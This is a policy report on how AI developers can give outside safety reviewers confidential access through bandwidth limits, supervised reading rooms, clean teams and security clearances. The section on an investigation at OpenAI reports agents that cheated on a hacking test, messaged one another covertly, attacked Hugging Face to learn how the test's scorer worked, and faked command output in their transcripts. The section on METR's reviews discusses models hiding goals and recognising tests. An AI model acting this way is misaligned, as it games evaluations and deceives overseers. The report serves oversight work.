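How easily someone can take an item depends largely on its size. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 1 TB. If the developer allows only 1 GB a day to leave the machines that hold the weights, copying them all takes 1,000 days. A thief who stored each weight in half a byte, which may make the model slightly worse, would still need 500 days. The limit has to cover all outgoing traffic combined, because a thief with ten accounts, each allowed 1 GB a day, could take the original file in 100 days.

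Notes are much smaller than model weights. Twenty typed pages hold about 60,000 characters, or 60 kB, which is enough to describe a training method in some detail. At a steady 1 GB a day, a reviewer could send them out in about five seconds. If the developer cut the allowance to 60 kB a day, copying the weights would take more than 45,000 years, but a reviewer could still send out a full set of notes every day. A reviewer could also memorise the main points without sending any data.

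A limit of 1 GB a day would let 20 GB of transcripts out over 20 business days, or nearly seven million pages of text. A rival might find that much raw chain of thought very useful for distillation, so a limit designed to protect weights may be far too high for transcripts.

Limits on data volume therefore protect weights well but do little to protect ideas. For those, the developer has to control who reads which documents and under what conditions, for instance in a reading room that nobody can take copies out of. Hurel and colleagues accordingly propose different controls for the two risks. They suggest environments that allow no exports, and hardware enclaves for the weights, to prevent theft of the model. They rely more on need-to-know approval, access restricted to the task, and contract terms to prevent reconstruction.

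### Added risk and existing risk

Confidential material also leaks without reviewers' involvement. In March 2026, a misconfigured content system left nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's internal files open to the public, and five days later a routine software update included the source code of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) blames weak operational infrastructure. In a 2025 case, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing details of the systems Google uses to train AI. Ordinary customers can also be a threat. OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models by sending automated queries through OpenAI's standard interface.

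The number of people who already have access gives a rough baseline. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, guessed that thousands of people could use Mythos Preview across the organisations that had it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying that a leak "was bound to happen". If his guess was right, a review team of ten would have increased the number of users by less than one per cent.

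An invented example shows how to estimate the added risk. Suppose 1,000 employees can see a document, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is then about 9.5 per cent. Adding ten equally careful reviewers raises it by about 0.1 percentage points. If each reviewer is ten times as likely to leak as an employee, perhaps because of weaker security, adding the ten raises it by about 0.9 points.

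The result changes if only 20 employees know the secret. Their combined chance of a leak is 0.2 per cent, and ten equally careful reviewers raise it to 0.3 per cent. The chance is still small, but it is one and a half times as high. The developer should therefore estimate the baseline separately for each item, because hundreds of staff may have read a safety case while only one team understands a training method.

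These calculations assume that people leak independently of one another, which is doubtful. A single breach of a reviewer's network could expose the work of everyone on the team, and a spy might target an organisation that serves four developers rather than an employee of one. The calculations also ignore the benefits of review, since a reviewer who finds a gap in the company's monitoring reduces the baseline risk for everybody.

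The baseline changes as developers improve their security. From April 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic admits this effort missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". As a company closes its own gaps, any weakness on the reviewer's side makes up a larger share of the remaining risk. Reviewers who want deeper access therefore have reason to meet the developer's security standards for the material they handle.

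### Is security a pretext?

Developers who want to avoid scrutiny can say that a review is too risky. The first recommendation in RUSI's summary of the work by Hurel and colleagues is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. Some companies welcome outside researchers, while others give them almost no access to unreleased models. If security alone explained these policies, companies with similar secrets would probably behave more alike, though some may be less able to protect what they share.

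Companies also accept comparable risks when it suits them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that AI developers have treated access by governments, independent evaluators and cybersecurity defenders differently, although the national security debate tends to group them together. Anthropic let dozens of organisations use Mythos Preview to secure their own software, so it would struggle to argue that a vetted safety reviewer could not safely query the same model.

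The developers' reply has some merit. Customers can query a model but can't see its training data or internals, so the comparison holds only for the shallowest kinds of access. A leak of weights or ideas can't be undone, and the developer would bear much of the harm, while the public gets much of the benefit of the review. Someone also reportedly got into Mythos Preview through an outside contractor.

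Anthropic's conduct in the summer of 2026 is some evidence against the suspicion that security is a pretext for refusing outside access. The break-ins gave it a strong excuse to end outside cyber testing permanently, but it resumed the tests within six weeks under published conditions. It also signed an agreement with METR for an extendable eight-week investigation that gives wide access to transcripts and lets staff share confidential information. However, this is one company's account of its own behaviour, and the new rules cover cyber tests, which are weak evidence of whether it would open its training records.

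Reviewers can test a refusal by asking the developer to name the item at risk, how it would leak, and a control that would make access acceptable. The threat of stolen weights is no reason to stop someone reading a safety case. A worry that twenty pages of training details could reach a rival is more credible, but it may justify a different arrangement, such as a clean team, rather than a refusal. The reviewer should also ask who already sees the material. If an outside contractor sees it and the reviewer accepts equally strict terms, the developer needs a reason other than security to refuse.

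## Running a supervised reading room

Supervised reading rooms are much older than today's AI companies, which can borrow the rules from three existing versions.

The first comes from US patent cases, in which a company accused of copying often has to let the other side's experts inspect its source code. A court sets the terms in a protective order. The federal court for the Northern District of California, which includes Silicon Valley, has a model version called the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*.

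The second comes from the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a treaty the EU and US negotiated in secret and never concluded. Legislators wanted to see the drafts, so officials opened guarded rooms, first in Brussels and later in national capitals. The Council of the European Union's *Improving access of Member States to certain classified documents* (2015) sets out the rules for the national rooms. The European Parliament's *Specific modalities for the consultation of TTIP non-consolidated and consolidated documents* (2015) covers the Parliament's own.

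Statistical agencies run the third kind. In the US Census Bureau's research data centres, for example, approved researchers analyse confidential records about people and firms, and staff check every result before it leaves the centre.

Patent inspection is the closest of these to a safety review, since the experts are looking for evidence against the owner of the material.

### Before the reviewers arrive

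The developer starts by numbering the documents and listing them in an index with each one's title, date, version, author and length. The index should also list anything the developer has decided to withhold, with the reason. The index makes it harder for the developer to leave out an awkward document unnoticed, and the numbers make it possible to check whether every copy has come back. However, the index is only as complete as the developer makes it. Reviewers can test it by following references. If a safety case cites a test report that isn't in the index, they should ask for the report.

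Companies are also tempted to mark too much as secret. The Northern District of California's order requires owners to mark only the parts of a document that qualify. If the other side challenges a marking and the two cannot agree, the owner has to ask the court to uphold it, normally within 21 days, or lose the protection. A developer and a reviewer have no judge, but the mediator who settles their access disputes could also rule on challenged markings.

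Next, the developer approves readers by name, which keeps out competitors and anyone using a borrowed login. Under the patent order, a party that wants to show secret material to an expert sends the owner the expert's CV, current employer, and paying clients over the past five years. The owner then has 14 days to object in detail. If talks over the following week fail, the party can ask the court for permission, and the owner has to prove that the risk outweighs the need. A safety agreement could copy this rule, because it admits the reader unless the developer makes a case for refusal. The reader gives up some privacy and may wait up to three weeks, or longer if the dispute reaches a judge.

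The patent rule excludes any expert who has ever worked for either party or for a competitor of either. That exclusion would work badly for AI safety reviews, because many people who know where to look for problems in an AI company learned that by working at one.

The order also includes an optional "prosecution bar" to limit how readers use what they remember. Anyone who has seen the secret material may not help write or amend patent applications on the same subject until two years after the case ends. Otherwise an expert could use what they had learned to draft a patent covering the rival's product. An AI developer might similarly ask a reviewer who has read its training methods not to do training work for a rival for a fixed period. The bar should be narrow because it limits the reviewer's future work, and a reviewer who reads only the minutes of release meetings has no reason to accept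 one. The patent version covers only a named subject and leaves experts free to challenge other people's patents.

### Working in the room

Patent experts read the code on a secured computer that is not connected to the internet or other machines. The Council of the European Union's rules went further, requiring staff to disable USB ports and CD burners and keep printers disconnected. These measures stop a reader, or an intruder using the reader's login, from copying files out in bulk.

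A supervised reading room leaves the reader unable to look anything up. In the Berlin TTIP room, members of parliament had paper dictionaries but no translation software, although the legal text was in English. The developer can help by loading reference works, cited papers and any analysis scripts the reviewers have sent ahead. The patent order already requires a searchable format, and there is no good security reason to give reviewers of AI material less.

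Readers also have to hand over their phones. eDiscovery Law's *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc* summarises a 2013 case in which the court approved a phone ban after Apple promised to provide a landline.

Rules on notes varied even among the TTIP rooms. The European Parliament issued special watermarked paper and let members take their handwritten notes home. Visitors in Berlin could take notes but not copy out quotations, according to Correctiv's *35 square meters of transparency* (2016). The Council's general rule was that notes must not amount in practice to a copy. Copying a long document by hand is slow, but anyone can still write down the main idea of a training method. Handwritten notes are also less precise, so a reviewer who concludes that a safety case depends on an untested assumption may be unable to quote the sentence that proves it.

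Experts reviewing source code in patent cases can ask for paper copies of short extracts that are reasonably necessary for court papers and reports, but they must do their general reading on screen. Code owners have sought stricter limits. eDiscovery Law's *Farstone Tech., Inc. v. Apple, Inc* (2014) describes a proposal to treat printing more than 30 pages as presumptively excessive and to cap the total at 250 pages or a tenth of the code, whichever was greater. The court rejected the numbers as arbitrary. For an AI review, the equivalent would be numbered extracts of the passages that support each finding, which the reviewers or a neutral third party could keep in a locked cabinet.

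In the *EPL Holdings* case, the court also let Apple require the other side's experts to take notes on an encrypted computer that Apple supplied. Safety reviewers should be wary of this arrangement unless the company cannot read or delete the notes.

Someone has to supervise the room and log what people read. Visitors to the national TTIP rooms signed a logbook that recorded their name and organisation, the documents they consulted, and when they came and went. A log helps trace leaks, and readers who know this are likely to be more careful. The US agreed to the national rooms only on trial and could withdraw its texts from any or all of them after a leak, so one careless reader could have ended access for everyone.

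Watermarks also help trace documents. In *What I didn’t read in the TTIP reading room*, German MP Katja Kipping reports that the texts she saw in the Berlin room were full of misspellings such as "teh", which she suspected officials had planted to identify copies. Neither measure is foolproof. In May 2016 Greenpeace Netherlands published 248 pages of the TTIP drafts without saying who had supplied them.

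The company can also learn from logs and supervision what interests the reviewers, which gives it time to prepare an explanation. Under the patent order, the owner may watch readers only to check that they aren't recording or copying anything, and the readers' side keeps the record of who has seen the code. Reviewers of AI safety material could ask for a neutral person to hold the log and open it only after a suspected leak.

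### Taking findings out and coming back

At the end of a visit to the European Parliament's reading room, staff checked that the visitor had returned the complete documents. This prevents theft of the papers but doesn't stop visitors from taking secrets out in their notes.

Research data centres have a more demanding check, because a result that looks harmless can reveal a secret when combined with another. If a researcher publishes an average profit of $5 million for eleven firms, and then an average of $4 million for ten of them, a reader can work out that the eleventh firm made $15 million ($55 million minus $40 million). Staff therefore have to compare each new result with those already released.

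An AI reviewer's findings can leak in the same way. A first draft might say that the company's monitors caught 46 of 50 staged attacks. If the company asks the reviewer to leave out one type of attack and the second draft reports 46 of 46, anyone with both drafts can work out that the monitors missed all four attacks of the omitted type.

Checking a reader's notes delays the reader by days and shows the company unfinished conclusions. An AI developer has a large stake in a safety review, unlike a statistical agency, which usually has little stake in what a researcher finds. The agreement should therefore give the checker a deadline and a written list of the kinds of detail to look for, and require a reason for each deletion. Publication needs a separate agreement.

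The first visit usually raises questions, so the right to ask for more material should include a right to return. The agreement can set a deadline for answers and require the two sides to talk before they escalate a dispute. The patent order requires them to speak rather than exchange letters. Follow-up visits correct misunderstandings and stop a developer from waiting for the review to run out of time. They also mean more travel for reviewers and, if the company is slow, a delayed report.

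### What readers have complained about

Kipping had two hours to read about 300 pages, or 24 seconds a page. At two minutes a page, which is still fast for a treaty, she would have needed ten hours. The European Parliament's room also offered two-hour slots, normally to one person at a time, and its regular opening hours in 2015 allowed 18 such visits a week. According to IISD's *European Commission gives in to pressures for increased transparency of TTIP texts*, all 751 members gained access to the joint EU–US drafts that December. At that rate, one visit each would have taken 42 weeks.

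Kipping also objected that she couldn't bring a specialist, even one with a security clearance. She argued that a phrase such as "science-based regulations" looks harmless to a layperson, while a trade lawyer might see it as grounds for attacking European food rules. A safety case raises the same problem, because a biologist and a machine-learning engineer may notice different flaws.

The Independent's *TTIP* reports complaints from members of the European Parliament that confidentiality agreements bound them after their visits. This is a serious restriction for legislators, who read a draft treaty in order to argue about it in public. A safety reviewer can accept more secrecy if the agreement allows them to state a conclusion publicly.

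Correctiv's description confirms that the Berlin room opened for only two hours at a time. Kipping publicly opposed the treaty and wanted the government to publish the text, so more reading time would not have satisfied her, but patent experts have similar complaints. Software Litigation Consulting's *Source Code & Software Patents*, a guide for lawyers and experts, notes that protective orders for source code are becoming more restrictive. It cites a 2012 article by Lydia Pallas Loren and Andy Johnson-Laird on overprotective orders, which covers supervisors in the room, handwritten-only notes and bans on studying the code elsewhere.

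### The investigation at OpenAI

The closest AI case is the investigation that followed the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. The three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they worked and what they found. The researchers took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000.

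The agents responsible had been taking a hacking test. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and began looking for ways to cheat. They were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked.

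The outside researchers got transcripts from OpenAI that included the agents' raw chains of thought, and they spoke in some depth with nine staff researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each set of data. The investigation was planned for two days on site but took six, over three visits.

| Visit (2026) | Material | What the researchers could conclude |
|---|---|---|
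| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, then about 200 more; all 1.2 million entries from the message board, late on the last day | Nothing with confidence, because they did not know how much was missing |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with more time to analyse them and the messages | The main kinds of message and how the agents' cooperation developed, but most of the relevant activity was still missing |
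| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts from a simple search, some of which they already had | A detailed sequence of events, based on almost all the agents that had used the board |

To measure the gap, the researchers took a random sample of messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. On the second visit, they could trace only three of the 15 sampled messages that concerned Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity. After the third visit, the researchers traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had produced them and probably identified the agent behind another six.

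Wijk and colleagues don't accuse OpenAI of hiding anything. The company chose the early transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face, and a search like that finds what the company already knows to look for. Between the first two visits, the researchers proposed a broader set of data, but OpenAI kept using the existing transcripts because collecting more would take substantial time. It produced the fuller set after the tests had shown how much was missing, so the right to ask again and the second set of records proved essential.

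The fuller set changed the findings. The researchers did not learn until the third visit that agents had faked the output of some commands in their own transcripts. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts. They also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had believed was a stage of one of the agents' projects, was an agent's name.

The researchers had too much material to read unaided, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. There were 1,300 transcripts, and many ran to several million tokens (a token is a chunk of text, on average about three-quarters of a word). Even if each had held only a million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all. OpenAI raised the agents' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute over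 the three visits.

The AI agents made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a long time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and one failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious file submission as a routine test. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents involved, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The researchers checked what they could by hand, but didn't have time to read closely all of the agents' analysis, which ran to well over a thousand pages.

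Reviewers who can't trust the developer's model might prefer to choose a different one, but sending the transcripts to a rival's model would take confidential material out of the room. They could instead load a model with published weights onto the offline machine. It would probably be less capable, but it would give them a second analysis from a system that wasn't involved in the events.

A room run on the TTIP rules, with two-hour slots and no search tools, would have been useless for this investigation. The reviewers would have read a few transcripts OpenAI chose and had no way to estimate what was missing. The first visit showed that good tools weren't enough without time, and even six days left large questions open. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation, including an attempt to trace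 the behaviour to its origins in training, could take weeks or months.

OpenAI also benefited from the arrangement. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. OpenAI could redact the researchers' report before publication, but it also kept inviting them back when they reported gaps in the data, which a company running the exercise for appearances would have had little reason to do.

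### What belongs in a reading room

Reading rooms work best for documents that a person can read in full. Unredacted risk reports and safety cases are good candidates, because the passages that a company removes from the public version are often short and valuable for their ideas. Records of how a company decided on a release are also good candidates. They may come to a few hundred pages, and reviewers will still need to interview the people involved.

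The developer can use the index to work out how long the room must stay open. If three reviewers each need to read 600 pages at three minutes a page, each needs 30 hours. Doubling that to allow for notes, discussion and follow-up questions, the developer should plan to keep the room open for about a week and a half of full working days. It pays for a supervisor throughout and for some of its engineers' time, which is cheap compared with most alternatives.

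A reading room is a poor choice for reviewing large collections of transcripts or monitoring logs. Anthropic's search for further break-ins covered about 481 million transcripts, so reviewers checking a claim about "all" sessions would have to run software over the records and then read a sample. The room is still a sensible place to read that sample, provided the reviewers select it or can see how the developer selected it.

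Reviewers also can't run experiments in a reading room. Those who want to know whether fine-tuning brings back a dangerous ability need to work with the model, and reading about the developer's own attempt is a weak substitute. They can read the test report in the room first to decide which experiments to repeat under another arrangement.

### Signs of a room that exists for show

Strict rules don't by themselves mean that a company is avoiding scrutiny, because the patent rules are strict and experts still build cases under them. The following are more worrying:

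- There is no index, so reviewers can't tell what they haven't seen.
- Reviewers have no right to ask for more material, or the company can refuse without giving a reason.
- The company keeps the reviewers' notes, or can read them before the reviewers have reached a conclusion.
- The time allowed bears no relation to the number of pages.
- The company bars the specialists who could understand the documents, even after they have accepted the same terms as everyone else.
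- The text isn't searchable, although the computer is offline and search would add no risk.

Before the visit, reviewers can ask the company to change any of these terms. If it won't, they may still learn something useful in the room, but their report should state how many hours they had, which documents they asked for and which ones the company refused to show them.

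## Using a clean team to pass on conclusions without the evidence

A reading room controls how reviewers see a document, but the public still gets only the redacted version. Readers of that version need to know whether the missing passages would change its conclusion. A clean team can read the full document, publish only its own conclusions, and so tell them.

### How clean teams work in mergers

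A company that wants to buy another needs to know its prices, costs and plans. But the two are often competitors, and they have to keep competing until the deal closes, because it may fall through. If they know each other's prices before then, they may stop undercutting each other. While reviewing a hair transplant company's proposed merger, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, found that the two firms' chief executives had repeatedly exchanged details of planned products, price floors and discounts. The FTC charged the company over these exchanges, though it didn't challenge the merger.

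The FTC advises companies in this position to let only a clean team study the sensitive data. Nobody responsible for pricing, strategy or competitive planning may join. Outside lawyers vet each member, including anyone added later, and the companies can bring in consultants.

Clean team members may discuss the data with one another and the consultants, but not with business colleagues. If executives need a report, it should contain only combined figures that don't identify anyone, and a lawyer checks it before it goes out. For example, the team might report that merging the two purchasing departments would save $30 million to $40 million a year, without giving any supplier's price. When the process ends, members destroy the documents. According to the FTC, making bidders also destroy their own analysis of the data reduces the risk of later misuse.

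The FTC's guidance sets no waiting period before clean team members can do competing work. It excludes people based on their current jobs, so a member could move into pricing a month later unless the companies' own agreement forbids it. An AI developer that wants a waiting period would do better to start from the two-year bar in US patent cases.

Clean teams also have an advantage in mergers that they lack in AI reviews. The buyer helps choose the team that advises it, and if the deal closes, the buyer sees the data and can check the advice. In an AI review, the public relies on the team's conclusions, but the developer chooses the team and may never publish the evidence.

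### METR's first review

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covers the risk that the company's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would commit sabotage on their own initiative and so contribute to a later catastrophe. It describes the work as practice for obligations Anthropic might face in future. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains how an outside team checked the report.

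A small group at METR received the draft, with the planned redactions marked, on 20 August, and METR's review is dated 28 October. The group also read an internal critique, samples of data from tests of the models' goals, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a dangerous level of autonomy in Opus 4. It could also question Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel.

METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training had not penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its chain of thought, since a model trained that way might learn to hide them. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A team that only read the document would not have learned of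 this evidence.

To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies in the one interview it managed before publication, but one employee is a very small sample.

Anthropic asked METR to comment on the redactions under four headings:

- scope: what kind of information they covered
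- justification: whether METR agreed with the company's public reasons
- balance: whether they weighed the company's interests fairly against the public's
- materiality: whether any of them bore on METR's disagreements with the report

METR found the redactions small, justified and clearly marked. They covered, for example, how Anthropic filters training data. Only one group mattered to METR's assessment. It included estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, counting better methods as extra computing, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that these should stay secret, but it couldn't directly verify the computing estimates. The public therefore had to trust METR about the most important withheld information, even though METR was itself relying partly on Anthropic.

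The published review lists three significant disagreements and nine minor ones, down from six and seventeen in an earlier draft. Two of the three significant disagreements concern concealment. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that hiding a bad goal might not be a complex task, because training could make it a habit that the model never put into words. A model might also learn to recognise a test without saying so, which would make Anthropic's tests of its goals less reliable. In the third, METR said Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because the models' abilities were limited.

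### The reviews of 2026

METR reviewed two more Anthropic documents in early 2026. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a report on Claude Opus 4.6, and the other review covers the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

| | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Opus 4.6 | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review period | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | 11 February to 4 March 2026 | 6 March to 27 April 2026 |
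| Unpublished material | Full report, internal critique, test samples, answers to questions, one interview | Full report, internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Supplement with internal critique, monitoring results and survey questions; material from the previous review |
| Main dispute | The model might hide bad goals without putting them into words | The model might recognise tests of its goals; little evidence about the limits of its abilities | A staff survey can't establish that the risk is very low |
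| Redactions | Justified; one group material | Five, all reasonable, though part of one passage could be public | None to assess |
| METR's view of the risk | Low | Very low but not negligible | Very low, but the report's evidence is inadequate |

METR checked the redactions in the Opus 4.6 report and questioned two of the labels. Anthropic had withheld one passage as intellectual property, but METR found that it was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic had withheld another for public safety, but the redaction also protected the company's own security.

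The team also passed on some awkward facts. METR reported that an automated scan for tasks that rewarded seeking power had failed to run on 4 per cent of Anthropic's training tasks, and that a basic human check of those tasks had found nothing more worrying. It also disclosed that one of Anthropic's experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to carry out secret side tasks.

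In the automated research review, METR had the questions from the survey of 16 employees as well as the published result. The lowest answer on whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 had put the chance at 40 per cent, they would have chosen this answer, and the published result would have looked just as reassuring. METR said it would probably have asked for much more information if it had not had other evidence, such as its own tests and months of public use.

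The automated research section contained no marked redactions, but it relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. METR didn't judge whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A clean team can truthfully report that the redactions hide nothing important even if the company left something important out of the document entirely. Readers should check whether the team is vouching only for the redactions or also for what the document omits.

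For its study of four developers in early 2026, METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, no redacted information from any of the companies had been important to its conclusions. This statement is useful to readers, but it can't cover material that the companies never showed METR.

### What Anthropic promises now

In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic says it will "work toward a practice" of public outside reviews of its risk reports. It commits to a review only when a report meets two conditions.

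A report qualifies for review if it covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and its public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge whether they agree with the conclusions. Anthropic would consider a model to have crossed the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further. The chief executive, the board, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can each decide that the public version leaves out too much. The trust can also request a review at any time, and it must approve the choice of reviewer.

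Reviewers get the whole report except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They must have relevant expertise, no financial interest in the company, and no close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic also excludes teams whose success depends entirely on it and similar companies.

Anthropic will ask for public comments within 30 days. METR spent about seven weeks on one section of the February report, and the August 2026 report was 186 pages long. The review starts after the chief executive has approved the report, so it may come too late to influence a decision about the model. Anthropic hopes that reviews will eventually be finished before the board and the trust consider a report.

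One important improvement on METR's terms is that the policy gives reviewers more freedom to publish. In both 2026 reviews, Anthropic could veto publication, and METR wants to limit the company to redacting sensitive details. Under the policy, reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. If Anthropic follows this as written, it can't suppress a critical review.

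The promise is weak because it applies only under narrow conditions. By Anthropic's own assessment, Opus 4.6 was below the research threshold, so today's rules wouldn't have required any of METR's three reviews. Some developers promise even less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 10 per cent for its use of external auditors, because the company said only that it "may" show unredacted versions to vetted outsiders.

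### Whether the public can trust the team

A clean team asks the public to believe a conclusion without seeing the evidence. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's risk reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. Similarly, the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately reassuring "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

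A clean team can reduce this problem if it checks more than the document. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that filters against biological weapons had been off for some contractors for eleven months. A team that read only an earlier report could not have found such a gap unless the company already knew about it and had written it down. Reviewers who could compare the report with system records would have had a better chance of finding it.

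Developers could also hire two teams that work without seeing each other's drafts. If each had a one in five chance of missing a flaw, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss it one time in 25. But their mistakes would be related if they read the same documents and questioned the same staff. It would be better for one team to read the report while the other interviews employees and samples the underlying records. A second team also means more people know the secrets. Anthropic's policy doesn't require two teams, and since July 2026 it has allowed the company to divide a report among several reviewers, so each section might be read by only one outside team.

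Employees can act as a second check. Anthropic promises to share the full report with at least 200 of them, and they can compare it with what the outside team publishes. They may hesitate to contradict their employer, although the company promises to protect staff who report breaches of the policy.

The easiest remedy is for the team to publish what it did and didn't check. METR published the assumptions it had asked Anthropic to confirm, but not the answers, and said that it had interviewed only one employee and couldn't verify the computing estimates. A good statement would also give the version of the report, the number of withheld passages the team read, any requests the company refused, and whether the company could block publication. Anthropic let METR say publicly that the two 2026 reviews were under way, so people would have noticed if either had never been published.

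### Keeping specialists away from rivals

A long ban on reviewing competitors would cause problems for reviewers. METR studied four developers over the same few weeks in 2026, which it couldn't have done if seeing one company's secrets had barred it from the others. Few organisations can do this work, and reviewers who have seen several companies can more easily notice when one has unusually weak monitoring.

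Developers still have reason to worry about know-how reaching a rival, and this concern has also come up in the 2026 negotiations over embedded reviewers. The narrow bar suggested for reading rooms would rule out only training work for a rival, so clean team members could go on reviewing other companies. The developer can also limit how many people at the review organisation see the material. In 2025, Anthropic at first shared its report with only a small team at METR, which later got permission to discuss it with the rest of its core staff.

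A team's publications can also reveal confidential information. METR reworded one passage of its Opus 4.6 review because the original wording revealed too much about how training had changed since the previous model. METR said the missing detail wasn't important to any of its major conclusions.

Dividing a report among reviewers makes more sense when no single team has the expertise to review all of it. METR didn't review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and said it lacked expertise in such fields. A specialist team could read those sections, but some of the people best qualified to judge them work with classified information.

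## Using reviewers who hold security clearances

Reviewers need a security clearance for a small but important part of the evidence about AI models. A clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may see classified information, which the law restricts to approved people. For example, a government weapons scientist can compare a model's answers with classified facts.

### How a reviewer gets a clearance

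In the US, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most background investigations. According to DCSA's *FAQs*, the aim is to decide whether someone is able and willing to protect secrets, based on their loyalty, character, trustworthiness and reliability. Anyone the government turns down can appeal.

People can't apply for a security clearance themselves. An employer with a classified government contract decides which jobs need access and nominates the employees, and the government decides whether to clear them. The employer also needs a facility clearance, which it can't apply for itself. According to DCSA, a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the employer, which must have a genuine need for access. A non-profit that works only under agreements with AI companies would first have to find an agency that wants its help.

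In the UK, the department responsible for a post sets the level of vetting. Some contractors can sponsor their own staff for vetting, but under the UK government's *IPSA Accreditation Guide* (2021), they must already do defence work and have at least 20 vetted people, or expect to reach that number within three years. A small review organisation would probably have to rely on a government department for sponsorship.

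The table gives the main levels, using DCSA's descriptions and the UK government's *National security vetting*.

| Level | What it opens | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| US Confidential and Secret | Information up to that level | National and local records; credit history |
| US Top Secret | Information up to Top Secret, though some programmes require further approval | A fuller background investigation, including record checks on a spouse or live-in partner |
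| UK Counter Terrorist Check | Certain sensitive sites, and material useful to terrorists | Criminal records and those of the Security Service (MI5) |
| UK Security Check | Regular access to Secret and occasional supervised access to Top Secret | The same, plus credit history |
| UK Developed Vetting | Regular access to Top Secret | The same, plus a full review of finances, a detailed interview and interviews with referees |

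Clearance holders may see only what their work requires, a rule known as need to know. A physicist cleared to Top Secret for work on submarines has no right to read a test about nuclear weapons. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD Facility Security Clearance Policy and Guidance* (2024), a company that keeps Secret material on its own premises also needs approval for each site. Reviewers without an approved office would have to work in one run by another organisation.

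A US clearance generally lasts only while the holder works for a cleared contractor and is likely to need access, and DCSA tells companies to limit the number of clearances. A review organisation therefore can't clear extra reviewers in case it needs them later.

### How long it takes

Official figures vary because they count different people in different ways.

| Applicants | Level | Result | What the figure covers |
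|---|---|---|---|
| US defence contractors, reported September 2026 | Top Secret | 243 days | Average of all cases |
| US defence contractors, reported September 2026 | Secret | 197 days | Average of all cases |
| Whole US government, January to March 2026 | High-risk posts, including Top Secret | 148 days | Fastest 90 per cent of cases |
| Whole US government, January to March 2026 | Moderate-risk posts, including Secret | 85 days | Fastest 90 per cent of cases |
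| UK, November 2022 | Developed Vetting | 54 per cent finished within 95 days | Target was 85 per cent |
| UK, November 2022 | Security Check and Counter Terrorist Check | 36 per cent finished within 25 days | Target was 85 per cent |

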